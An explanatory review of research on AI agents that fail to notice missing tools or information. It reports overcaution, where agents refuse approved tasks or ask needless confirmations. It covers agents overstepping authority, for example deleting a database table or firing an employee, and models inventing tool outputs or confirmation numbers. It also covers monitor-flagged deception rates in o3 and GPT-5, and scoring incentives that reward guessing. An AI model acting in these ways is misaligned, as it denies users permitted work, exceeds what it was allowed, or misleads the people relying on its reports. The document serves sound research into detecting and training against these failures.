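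OpenAI also used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures include all kinds of deception, some of it minor. In a separate test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, but that share could be lower in ordinary conversations if deception is rarer there.

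Most of the failures in this section happened in simulations, where no customer lost money or data. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a catalogue of 26 kinds of failure compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a record and the agent deletes the whole database table. In another, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent fires the employee. The catalogue describes what can go wrong when an agent proceeds without clear instructions or authority, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

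### The cost of stopping too often

Asking too many questions is also a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists needless requests for confirmation among the behaviours the company tracks as deceptive. It also reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less background than GPT-5.2 did in conversations about health. This makes its answers more precise when the user has already supplied enough, but it is worse at seeking information that may be missing.

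Liu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by adding a warning to the agents' instructions. The stronger of the warning's two versions told agents to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't.

| Model | Passed sound tasks | Stopped on flawed tasks | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 85% | 44% → 75% | 40% → 63% |
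| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 88% | 43% → 67% | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 56% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 51% |

The warning helped the two models that had rarely stopped and hurt the one that was already cautious. To find out why, the researchers separated a model's ability to tell flawed tasks from sound ones (*d*′) from its reluctance to stop (*c*). Let *H* be the share of flawed tasks on which the model declines and *F* the share of sound tasks on which it does:

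*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that declines both kinds of task equally often has a *d*′ of zero, however cautious it is.

With the stronger warning, Opus 4.7 declined 40.7% of sound tasks, up from 18.8%, but its *d*′, which measures how well it tells flawed tasks from sound ones, barely changed (from 1.73 to 1.77). Gemini 3 Flash's *d*′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the warning also improved its judgment. A developer might gain less from such a warning, because the researchers wrote this one with the eight kinds of flaw in mind. A milder, more general sentence raised Gemini's share of correct pairs to only 56%.

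Half of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, whereas most real requests are probably sound. If five in every 100 requests were flawed, the stronger warning would lead Opus 4.7 to stop correctly on about 0.7 more of those five and to interrupt about 21 more of the 95 sound ones. That is about 30 needless interruptions for each extra correct stop, compared with about four for Gemini 3 Flash. Thirty interruptions may be worth it to avoid one mistaken bank transfer, but not to avoid one badly filed email.

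### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

A developer can reserve the interruptions for the actions that matter most. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the harness check certain conditions whenever the agent tries to call a tool, and block the call if one of them isn't met. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- **Specification:** a required input is missing, so the agent asks the user for it.
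- **Verification:** the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, such as whether an earlier step worked. It makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails.
- **Authority:** the user hasn't approved this particular action. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for permission.

These checks run outside the model, so the agent can't forget them or decide to skip them. In the prototype, a separate model (GPT-4o) reads the conversation and decides whether the user has given permission.

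The researchers tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. The agent should have held back in 120 of them, and the user had explicitly approved the action in the other 24. The researchers compared agents with no safety policy, agents with a policy in the prompt, and agents with checkpoints.

| Model | Hazardous tasks blocked: no policy, prompt, checkpoints | Approved tasks completed: no policy, prompt, checkpoints |
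|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 83%, 90% | 79%, 4%, 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 78%, 90% | 71%, 79%, 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 63%, 88% | 92%, 83%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69%, 76%, 91% | 25%, 4%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 76%, 90% | 29%, 8%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 82%, 91% | 46%, 63%, 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74%, 78%, 88% | 54%, 67%, 83% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. For every model, checkpoints blocked more hazardous tasks than the prompt did. All the models except Llama also completed more approved tasks with checkpoints than with the prompt.

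Checkpoints can't have raised Opus 4.6's completion rate from 29% to 79% by themselves, because they can block a call but can't get a hesitant agent to make one. The three groups of agents also had different system prompts, which probably account for much of the rise. The sample is also small. Each approved task accounts for 4.2 percentage points of the completion rate, and the 144 tasks are variations on only 24 originals.

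The checkpoints didn't block roughly 10% of hazardous tasks. The researchers attribute this to agents that refused on their own and never called the tool. If they are right, those runs were harmless, and the checkpoints worked better than the table suggests.

For agents that operate a computer, OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow a confirmation policy written in its instructions, which developers can make stricter or looser. This policy is easier to change than a rule built into the model, but the model itself still has to apply it.

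Checkpoints also depend on what the developer knows to check. Someone has to record which inputs each tool requires and which actions need approval, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that this becomes a serious burden with hundreds of tools. An agent can also easily pass a check for missing inputs by guessing. In one of their examples, a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, and the company has two employees named Sarah. If the agent picks one and fills in her employee number, the field is no longer empty, and only the permission check can still stop the payment.

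A checkpoint can't detect that an agent has skipped a step. When the Lisbon agent places two holds and reports the trip as booked, it has supplied every required input, the holds are harmless, and it never makes a payment call that the harness could block. To catch this mistake, the developer would need a check at the end of the task that compares the agent's final message with the status of the reservations.

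## How training affects admitting a gap

A check that compares an agent's final message with the actual reservations can also score the agent during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the Lisbon agent learns to admit that it can't pay therefore depends partly on the score it gets for doing so.

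### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

If each error costs *c* points, the calculation used for the software contracts gives an expected score for answering of:

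*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold rises from 50% if the penalty for an error is one point to 90% if it is nine. Partial credit for abstaining also raises the threshold. If abstaining scores *f* and an error scores 0, a model should answer only if *p* is greater than *f*.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why models still make things up after developers have tried to stop them. They argue that the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Even if the text contains no mistakes, a model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, by the same Good–Turing reasoning used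 for the request log.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers compete on benchmarks that mostly don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose that the main benchmarks penalise errors and state in each question's instructions how confident the model should be before it answers.

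OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

### Objections to the incentive argument

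Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't separate the two empirically. Reward models, which score responses automatically during training, can add to the incentive that benchmarks create. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they can favour answers that sound confident and fluent over accurate ones.

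The argument also applies less directly to impossible tasks. If the Lisbon agent has no payment tool and the scoring program checks for a real payment, inventing a confirmation number and admitting the problem both score 0, so the task doesn't teach the agent to do either. The agent may still learn from solvable tasks to always deliver something, and then do the same when it can't pay. If the program checks only the final message, the invented number may get full marks.

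Penalties work only if a model compares its chance of being right with the threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* with 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a 75% threshold, the models abstained on an average of 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when a higher threshold should have increased it.

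In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so they didn't have to estimate it. The threshold still had almost no effect on whether they gave the answer. Leading models may do better. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

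These models hadn't necessarily been trained to follow such thresholds, so the results don't refute the proposal. But training may not be enough. When Moon trained one model to follow two thresholds, the model didn't consistently follow others, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. It seems to have learned when to abstain in a familiar format rather than how to apply a threshold.

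### The Reasoning Trap

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to admit that a tool is missing. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied tool hallucination in *The Reasoning Trap*. A model hallucinates in this sense when it invents a tool or its output, or uses an irrelevant tool as if it fitted the request. They chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

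In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, but the tool list is empty. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, it responded that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the list contains only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if the output claimed access to the missing tool, called an unsuitable one, or just answered the question.

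Yin and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same synthetic tool-use tasks, with the same reward. One version had to write out its thinking before acting, and the other called tools directly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
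| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the increase is associated with the thinking step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that thought first also learned much more from the training, with its score rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other version. It may have hallucinated more partly because it had learned more thoroughly to call tools. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because its no-tool hallucination rate rose more than twice as much as the other version's for each point gained on the task.

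Common benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The thinking version's score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its instruction-following scores fell by less than three points.

Both hallucination rates also rose as the researchers trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. They suggest that reinforcing confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes the result to the reward, because training on GSM8K rewards right answers but not declining. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since the model was both reasoning and never rewarded for declining. The version trained to act directly wasn't rewarded for declining either, yet it changed much less, which suggests that the reward isn't the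 only cause.

Changes in the model's internal states are inconclusive. The mathematics training changed them more on requests for tools than on mathematics problems, while the tool training changed them by similar amounts on both.

Yin and colleagues also compared existing models that reason with versions that don't, or the same model with its thinking mode off and on.

| Model | No tool, without and with reasoning | Distractor, without and with reasoning |
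|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Models hallucinated more with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the increase varied widely. The most extreme results come from two older, small models. All the Qwen3 models had much lower hallucination rates on the no-tool test, and Qwen3-8B's results with and without thinking differed by only four requests out of 296.

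The no-tool test also provides little evidence about whether a model notices subtle gaps. The request names a tool and the tool list is empty, so the model hardly needs to work out what is missing. A high rate on this test shows that a model will accept a user's false assumption that the tool exists.

### Why reasoning sometimes helps

In Cheng and colleagues' FeasiGen tests, by contrast, reasoning made two Qwen3.5 models better at stopping on impossible tasks and a third slightly worse.

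Differences in the prompts may explain much of the conflict. FeasiGen's prompt includes an instruction to check feasibility, but the system prompt in the no-tool test only describes the model as a helpful assistant. In the distractor test, the system prompt instructs reasoning models to think and then call functions, and doesn't mention declining. Extra thinking may help a model do whatever the prompt emphasises, which is checking feasibility in FeasiGen and calling a tool in the distractor test.

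The tests also measure different things. A model that admits it has no payment tool and then suggests some websites would probably pass the test by Yin and colleagues, but it might fail FeasiGen's because it didn't give a stop signal. A model could therefore improve on one test and get worse on the other.

Model family also matters, as the gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 shows. Size is a less convincing explanation. Reasoning raised the no-tool rate by 26 points for the 4B Qwen3 model and by 2.4 points for the 235B model, but in FeasiGen the largest Qwen3.5 model was the one that reasoning made worse.

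Training a model to reason is also different from switching on reasoning in a finished model. The jump to 90.2% followed training that never rewarded declining. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B raised their no-tool rates by less than four points. But it raised Qwen3-8B's distractor rate by 21 points, so this difference doesn't resolve the conflict either.

OpenAI's results with GPT-5 suggest that reasoning doesn't necessarily lead models to make things up. GPT-5 with thinking reasons before it answers, as o3 does, but it was much less deceptive than o3 about missing images and tools after OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting such problems. To find out how much the prompt matters, researchers could run the same models with reasoning on and off under both prompts and score every response by both measures.

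### Instructions and preference training

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to use any tools it hasn't been given. When Yin and colleagues did this with the model they had trained to think first, its no-tool hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%, and its distractor rate from 100% to 98.9%. The instruction didn't include a step for checking the tool list or a response to give when a tool was missing.

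Prompts that offer a way to decline can have a much larger effect, as Moon's 91% shows, but they can also make a model decline too often. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage selective answering without changing the model. According to Moon, *I-CALM* found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, and that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B answer far fewer questions. A prompt can get a model to express doubts it already has or could have if it checked, but it doesn't give the model a new ability to find gaps.

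Yin and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In some pairs the tool was missing, and the better response admitted this while the worse one invented the tool and its output. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, they also included pairs where the tool was available and the worse response needlessly refused instead of using it.

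After DPO, the no-tool rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8% and the distractor rate from 100% to 71.4%. The model's score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. DPO thus reversed about 62% of the increase in hallucination that the earlier training had caused, but also about 48% of the gain in skill. The model still hallucinated more than it had before either kind of training. Results from one preference method on one small model are not enough to support Yin and colleagues' claim that the trade-off between reducing hallucination and keeping skill is unavoidable.

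The DPO experiment also doesn't show that the model learned to recognise new kinds of gap, because the training pairs and the tests both involved missing tools. A better test would include other gaps, such as a tool that returns incomplete data or a request with no travel date, and would compare each with a similar task the agent can complete.

### Rewarding a safe fallback

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a way to teach models caution without labelling which tasks are too hard. A model scores 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value *f* between 0 and 1 for a fallback, such as saying "I don't know", undoing changes or handing the task to another model.

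Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and *f* is 0.4. Attempting a task earns 0.2 on average and falling back earns 0.4, so training favours falling back. Once the model almost always falls back, it has too few successes to learn from. In a simple maze task, a model trained with a standard method stopped falling back when *f* was 0.1 and always fell back when *f* was 0.3 or more. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such collapses and notes that several other teams had run into them.

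The new method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − *f*) × log P(success) + *f* × log P(no error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that hardly ever succeeds to try. In practice, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and the method divides credit among them. Suppose *f* is 0.4 and, of 32 attempts, one succeeds, 23 fall back and eight are errors. The ordinary reward gives the success 2.5 times as much as a fallback, while GracefulRL, as set up for language models, gives it about 20 times as much credit. If every attempt fails because the task is impossible, only the second term has any effect, and the model learns to fall back.

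If attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability *p* below *f*, this objective is highest when the model makes an attempt with probability (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*). With *f* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.2, the model would try a quarter of the time, whereas a model following the threshold formula would never try. The occasional attempts help the model keep learning but also produce some errors.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with five values of *f*, each paired with a sentence such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

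That is a large gain, but the cautious model still guessed at times. With errors at 79.1%, the success rate was at most 20.9%, so at the cautious setting it was at most 17.8%. So at most two-thirds of the model's remaining answers were right, although *f* was 0.8. The model had also lost at least 15% of its correct answers.

The model sometimes gave a reason when it declined. On one geometry problem, it wrote that it might need techniques or theorems it couldn't recall. That looks like a known unknown, although the stated reason may not be why it declined.

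GracefulRL also worked in Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game. With *f* at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and made one of these errors in 17.0%. Its errors rose sharply late in the game, when a risky move might still win and a safe one earned nothing.

The method has drawbacks besides lost successes. It needs many attempts at each task, and in the maze the most cautious setting collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64. Someone must also define a safe fallback for each kind of work, which is harder for a half-completed booking than for a mathematics problem. The researchers haven't tested it on coding agents or other long tasks.

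### A new skill or a familiar habit?

AbstentionBench offers some evidence of whether caution learned on mathematics carries over to other gaps. Its questions with false premises or missing details differ from mathematics problems that are answerable but too hard for the model. The GracefulRL model's average F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at *f* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *f* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size.

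This is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears. About 44.7% of the questions in the pooled sample were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62. The prompt also gave the GracefulRL model an explicit "I don't know" option, and Moon's results suggest that offering such an option alone can greatly increase abstention. On the other hand, the benchmark has no separate class for questions that are too hard for the model, so some sensible refusals count against it. GPT-5's training on missing images and tools seems to have carried over only modestly, since it did little better than o3 on AbstentionBench.

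A reward based on the real outcome has the same limit as a calibrated forecast. It could make the Lisbon agent cautious without teaching it what is missing. If the scoring program marks a trip as failed whenever the hold lapses, the agent may learn to hand such trips to a person without learning that payment is the missing step.

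## Searching for tools and skills not in view

An agent that has learned caution may hand the Lisbon trip to a person even though the company has a payment tool the agent never saw. A large organisation can have thousands of tools, too many to describe in one prompt, so some developers show the agent only a few and let it search a catalogue for the rest. In active tool discovery, the agent describes a capability it needs and searches for a matching tool, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

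Searching can make an agent aware of something it lacks. To search for a tool, the agent has to write down what it needs, and if it finds nothing suitable, its own text now includes a record of the gap. The results can also point to a need it hadn't considered. Suppose the Lisbon agent searches for a way to book a hotel room and finds a tool with a required field for a payment card. The agent now has a reason to think about payment.

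Search helps only if the agent first suspects that something is missing. If it believes that a hold completes the booking, it has no reason to search, just as a decision maker who suspects nothing never takes the "explore" action in Halpern and colleagues' model. Having a separate planner list the required capabilities first might prompt more searches. This lowered the false continue rate in Cheng and colleagues' tests. A developer can also start the agent with an empty tool list, so that it has to search before it can do anything outside the conversation.

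### Asking for a tool by describing it

Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025) took the empty-list approach in *MCP-Zero*. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, in which a server is a program that offers a group of related tools. Their catalogue had 308 servers and 2,797 tools, whose definitions would take up about 248,000 tokens.

One instruction allows the model to say that it lacks a capability. If it can't do the task from its own knowledge, it writes a request with two fields. The first names the platform or area of permission, and the second names the operation and what it acts on. For the Lisbon trip, these might be "hotel payments" and "charge a card for a reservation".

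The system then converts the request and the catalogue's descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. It compares the first field with the servers to make a shortlist, then the second field with the tools on the shortlisted servers. If the two similarities are *s*₁ for the server and *s*₂ for the tool, the tool's score is:

score = (*s*₁ × *s*₂) × max(*s*₁, *s*₂)

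The last factor favours a strong match on one level over two moderate ones. A tool with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405, while one with 0.7 for both scores 0.343. The system adds the best match to the model's context. If the tool doesn't fit, the model can reword its request and search again.

On single requests from API-Bank, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right tool 69% of the time when all 48 definitions were in its prompt and 95% of the time with MCP-Zero. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash already chose correctly more than 94% of the time and improved only slightly. Average token use fell from 6,308 to 111. Searching with the user's own words found the right tool only 72% of the time, so having the model write the request helps.

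Searching did not help when the list of tools was already short. In longer conversations, Claude was right every time when it was given only the relevant tools (two or three, judging by the token counts), and 91% of the time when it had to search.

These results show that a model can describe a tool it needs, but not that it notices the need, because every test case had a right tool and the test required the model to find it. Fei and colleagues also let the model decide when to stop searching. If it concludes that no suitable tool exists, it falls back on its own knowledge. That may work for a history question, but paying for a hotel requires a tool, and an agent that tries without one may invent a confirmation number.

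### Finding tools that belong together

MCP-Zero can miss a tool whose description is vague, and it searches only for what the model requests. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a graph of 7,471 tools from 779 servers. A language model wrote example requests for each tool, extended some of them into tasks that need several tools, and extracted short goals such as "find a repository". The graph links each tool to the goals it serves and to other tools in the same tasks.

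A search starts from the tools and goals that best match the request and spreads along the links. For example, someone who asks for the distance between two national parks may need one tool to find their coordinates and another to calculate the distance. In principle, a search for a hotel tool could bring up a payment tool this way, even if the agent hadn't thought of payment. The paper doesn't separately test whether this happens.

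The researchers compared the two systems using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and the full catalogue of 7,471 tools. The last column shows the results when the agent received the tools of the correct servers without searching.

| Test | MCP-Zero | SING | Correct servers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe, tasks completed | 35.0% | 45.1% | 40.3% |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks passed | 34.0% | 40.2% | 65.2% |
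| MCP-Bench, overall score | 66.7% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

SING did better on all three tests, though only slightly on MCP-Bench. On MCP-Universe it even beat the agent that received the correct servers, perhaps because it put fewer irrelevant tools in the prompt. On MCP-Atlas it was far behind. There, the five servers it ranked highest included an average of about 32% of the needed ones, compared with 20% for MCP-Zero. (The paper defines this measure as whether at least one needed server appeared, but its other figures fit only an average share.)

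Shi and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures on MCP-Atlas by cause. In a retrieval failure, the agent asks for the right thing and the search doesn't find it. In a query failure, the agent never expresses the need, for example because it overlooks a step that the task implies. SING reduced retrieval failures from 156 to 91, but total failures fell only from 329 to 299. Other failures rose from 173 to 208, partly because more runs got far enough to fail later. A better search engine can't do much about query failures, which are most like the Lisbon agent's failure.

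### Requests that no tool can serve

An agent with a large catalogue also needs to recognise when it contains nothing suitable. To test this, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ETOM*, had to write requests that none of 2,375 tools could serve, which is harder than removing one tool from a short list. They did it in four stages:

1. Software grouped the tools by the meaning of their descriptions, and a language model labelled each group, which produced a map of what the catalogue could do.
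2. One model proposed everyday tasks that seemed to fall outside the map, and GPT-4.1 tried to solve them with the existing tools. If the task still looked unsolvable, it counted as a gap.
3. A model wrote requests for each gap in the voices of different users, such as a student or a business analyst.
4. For each request, the researchers retrieved the most similar tools, and another model checked that none of them would do.

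This left 91 requests covering 31 gaps. The table shows how often seven models rejected these requests with two search systems, MCP-Zero and ToolShed. ToolShed searches all the tools as one list and tries several wordings.

| Model | Rejected with MCP-Zero | Rejected with ToolShed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 77% |
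| Ministral 8B | 52% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 27% |

With a hybrid of the two systems, Llama 3 8B rejected only 14%. All these models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

Dong and colleagues write that none of the systems had an explicit check for requests outside the catalogue, so rejection depended on the model. However, their appendix describes a self-reflection step, added to both MCP-Zero and ToolShed, that let the model reject such requests. The systems also began by sorting requests into those that needed tools and those that needed only conversation, so some of the rejections may be cases where the model simply replied conversationally.

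The gaps were also fairly obvious, since they involved tasks such as acting in the physical world. A catalogue with ten hotel tools and no way to pay would be a harder test, because a search for "pay for hotel" would return ten plausible results. As with the false continue rate, an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4.1 was the best at rejecting, but with MCP-Zero it found the right tool for only 63% of the simplest requests, against 71% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of its errors may have been needless rejections.

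### A better method behind a working one

Real tool catalogues change over time, unlike the one in ETOM. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the tool catalogue. The agent talks to a simulated user who reveals details only when asked, and it succeeds if it makes all the required changes to a database, even if it also makes others.

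Between versions, the researchers rename tools, change their inputs, split one tool into several, or merge several into one. They remove some of the old tools and keep others alongside the new ones. Some tool descriptions become incomplete or out of date. But they reject any change that would make one of the original capabilities unavailable, so every task remains possible in every version.

The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent notices that it can't do something. When an old tool disappears, the agent has to find its replacement, and a failed call may alert it to the change. The agent gets no such signal if a better tool arrives while the old one still works. For example, if the Lisbon agent needs six calls to find and hold a flight and a room, and a new tool reduces this to four, the agent can keep making six calls and succeed every time.

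The next table shows the results for eight models, including GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. Recall is the share of the tools on the shortest path that the agent had in view after searching. Precision is the share of the tools in view that were on that path. Efficiency is the smallest possible number of calls divided by the number the agent made, averaged over its successful tasks.

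| Model | Success | Recall | Precision | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3% | 90% | 20% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 88% | 19% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 79% | 19% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 78% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 81% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 30.1% | 80% | 18% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 77% | 19% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.3% | 77% | 19% | 63% |
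| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0% | 70% | 18% | 62% |

If the shortest path used four tools, 90% recall and 20% precision would mean the agent had about 18 tools in view, including three or four of the right ones. The agents usually found the right tools, but they also found many others, some of which were older or overlapping versions of the same tool.

To find out what held the agents back, the researchers gave an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, progressively more help. Success and efficiency both rose as they removed tools from other domains, then tools irrelevant to the task, and finally outdated or redundant tools. The last step especially improved efficiency, so the model had trouble telling current, efficient tools from old ones. Adding the correct sequence of calls made no further difference. Many of the remaining failures must therefore come from using the right tools badly, so the best success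 rate of 42.3% is a poor measure of how often agents notice a tool.

Qiao and colleagues measure whether agents take advantage of new shortcuts with the Improvement Discovery Rate (IDR). It covers only tasks whose shortest path has become shorter since the previous version. For each task, let *S* be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, let *W* be the new shortest number of calls, and let *Ŵ* be the number the agent made:

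IDR = average of *S* × min(*W*/*Ŵ*, 1)

In the Lisbon example, an agent that switches to the four-call path scores 1. One that keeps making six calls scores 4/6, or about 0.67, although it has discovered nothing. An agent that always tries the four-call path but fails half the time scores 0.5. This third agent scores lower than the second because the measure mixes discovery with reliability.

Experience can strengthen an agent's old habits. The researchers tested four methods that let an agent write down skills, which are reusable notes on how to do a kind of task. All four helped with the first version of the catalogue, but in two later versions one method, AutoSkill, scored below an agent with no stored skills. In the third version, AutoSkill and another method, EvoSkill, scored zero on tasks whose shortest path had become longer, while the agent without skills scored 11%. A score of zero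 suggests that this group had few tasks, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The paper's remedy, STEWARD, records which skills depend on which tools. When the catalogue changes, STEWARD updates the affected skills and deactivates those whose tools have been removed. It can also search for more tools and skills during a task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, STEWARD's success rate averaged 39.0% over the six versions, compared with 36.4% for the best of the four methods. Its IDR was about four points higher than that of the best competitor in each version.

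Searching for tools during the task raised success by 8.7 points but barely improved the IDR. Searching for skills alone hardly helped. Only searching for both improved every measure, which suggests that an agent needs a new tool and guidance on when to use it.

In another experiment, GPT-5.5's IDR was 25.7% with a fixed skill library and 29.1% with one that STEWARD updated. Its overall success rose proportionally much less, from 39.6% to 40.8%, so at least some of the improvement in IDR probably came from finding shorter paths.

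A harness could help more simply by comparing the old and new catalogues and listing the changes for the agent. Models in AbsenceBench found added lines much more easily than missing ones, and with a list of additions, the agent would not have to suspect that a better tool exists.

### Building what the catalogue lacks

If no existing tool fits, an agent may be able to make one. It first has to work out what is missing, and its own difficulties may help it do so. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots that answer questions about what they have seen.

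Their system has two agents that share the robot's stored images. One, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, answers questions with a set of ready-made tools and a limited number of steps. The other is a coding agent that can write programs, install other models and take much longer. A script then looks through the first agent's records for signs of trouble:

- it ran out of steps and had to answer anyway
- it repeated the same call
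- it answered without looking at any images
- its answer differed from the coding agent's

None of these signs requires knowing the right answer. The coding agent groups the flagged questions by cause, checks which operations the first agent lacked, and turns its own solutions into tools for it. In one case, the robot had to count the phone booths that matched a photo, but its tools could search only by text, so the coding agent built a search by photo. In a trial run, the first agent had trouble when the robot had passed the same booth twice, so the coding agent added a step that merged repeated sightings.

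The new tools raised the first agent's success rate on questions about a simulated household from 38.3% to 63.8%. With the tools unchanged, its success rate rose from 37.5% to 65.8% on 597 questions from recordings that the coding agent hadn't seen. When the researchers built tools from the first agent's records alone, without the coding agent's solutions, the rate reached only 46.4%. The signs of trouble helped to locate the gaps, but about two-thirds of the improvement depended on the coding agent's own work on the problems.

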